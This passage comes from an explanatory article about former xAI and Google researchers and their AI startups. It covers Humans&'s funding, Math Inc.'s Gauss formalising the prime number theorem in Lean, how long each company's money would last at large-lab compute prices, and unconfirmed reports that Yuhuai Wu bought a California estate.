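Eric Zelikman, the first author of STaR, started Humans& after leaving xAI in September 2025. Noah Goodman, another of STaR's four authors, is a co-founder. The company wants to build AI that helps people work together, rather than agents that work alone. In January 2026 it raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, or more than $200 million for each of its around 20 employees. It had not released a product, so the valuation mostly reflected what investors hoped the team would do.

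#### Szegedy and formal mathematics

Christian Szegedy has stayed closest to the work he and Wu did at Google. He went on to Math Inc., whose program Gauss translates written proofs into Lean. In September 2025 the company announced that Gauss had taken three weeks to finish a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had proposed the project in January 2024, and volunteers had completed part of it over the next 18 months. Gauss still needed experts to guide it and to lay out the argument in ordinary language.

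This was a real achievement for a small company, which may have been ahead of everyone for a while. Thirteen months later, OpenAI got a new research proof into Lean in a day. The proofs differ too much for an exact comparison, but OpenAI's result shows how quickly a large laboratory with a general model can overtake a small team in its specialty.

#### How far the money goes

None of these companies has yet shown that it can match a large laboratory's general models, and only River seems to have close to enough money to try. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power, Zhang's $100 million would last about two and a half days, the money Humans& raised would last twelve, and River's would last 27. To succeed, they will have to choose problems that the laboratories neglect, and Epochal's choice looks sensible.

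### Wu since February

Wu has not publicly tested his claim. In mid-August, 鹭羽 wrote that half a year had passed with no news of a company, and as of early December there were still no reports of a company or a new job.

Wu has been in the news mainly because of reports that he bought a California estate for about $70 million, which Free Press Journal covered in *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion*. He has not confirmed the purchase. The buyer of record is a company registered a few weeks before the sale, and reporters connected it to Wu through circumstantial evidence, including the fact that the same estate agent had handled his previous purchase.

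If the reports are right, Wu could pay for a small team himself, as Zhang did, and wouldn't need to announce it to investors. Ten months of silence would be normal for a startup that wasn't raising money. Zhang and his partners left xAI in March and said nothing about Epochal until late November. The silence would be just as normal for someone who wanted a rest after three years at xAI.
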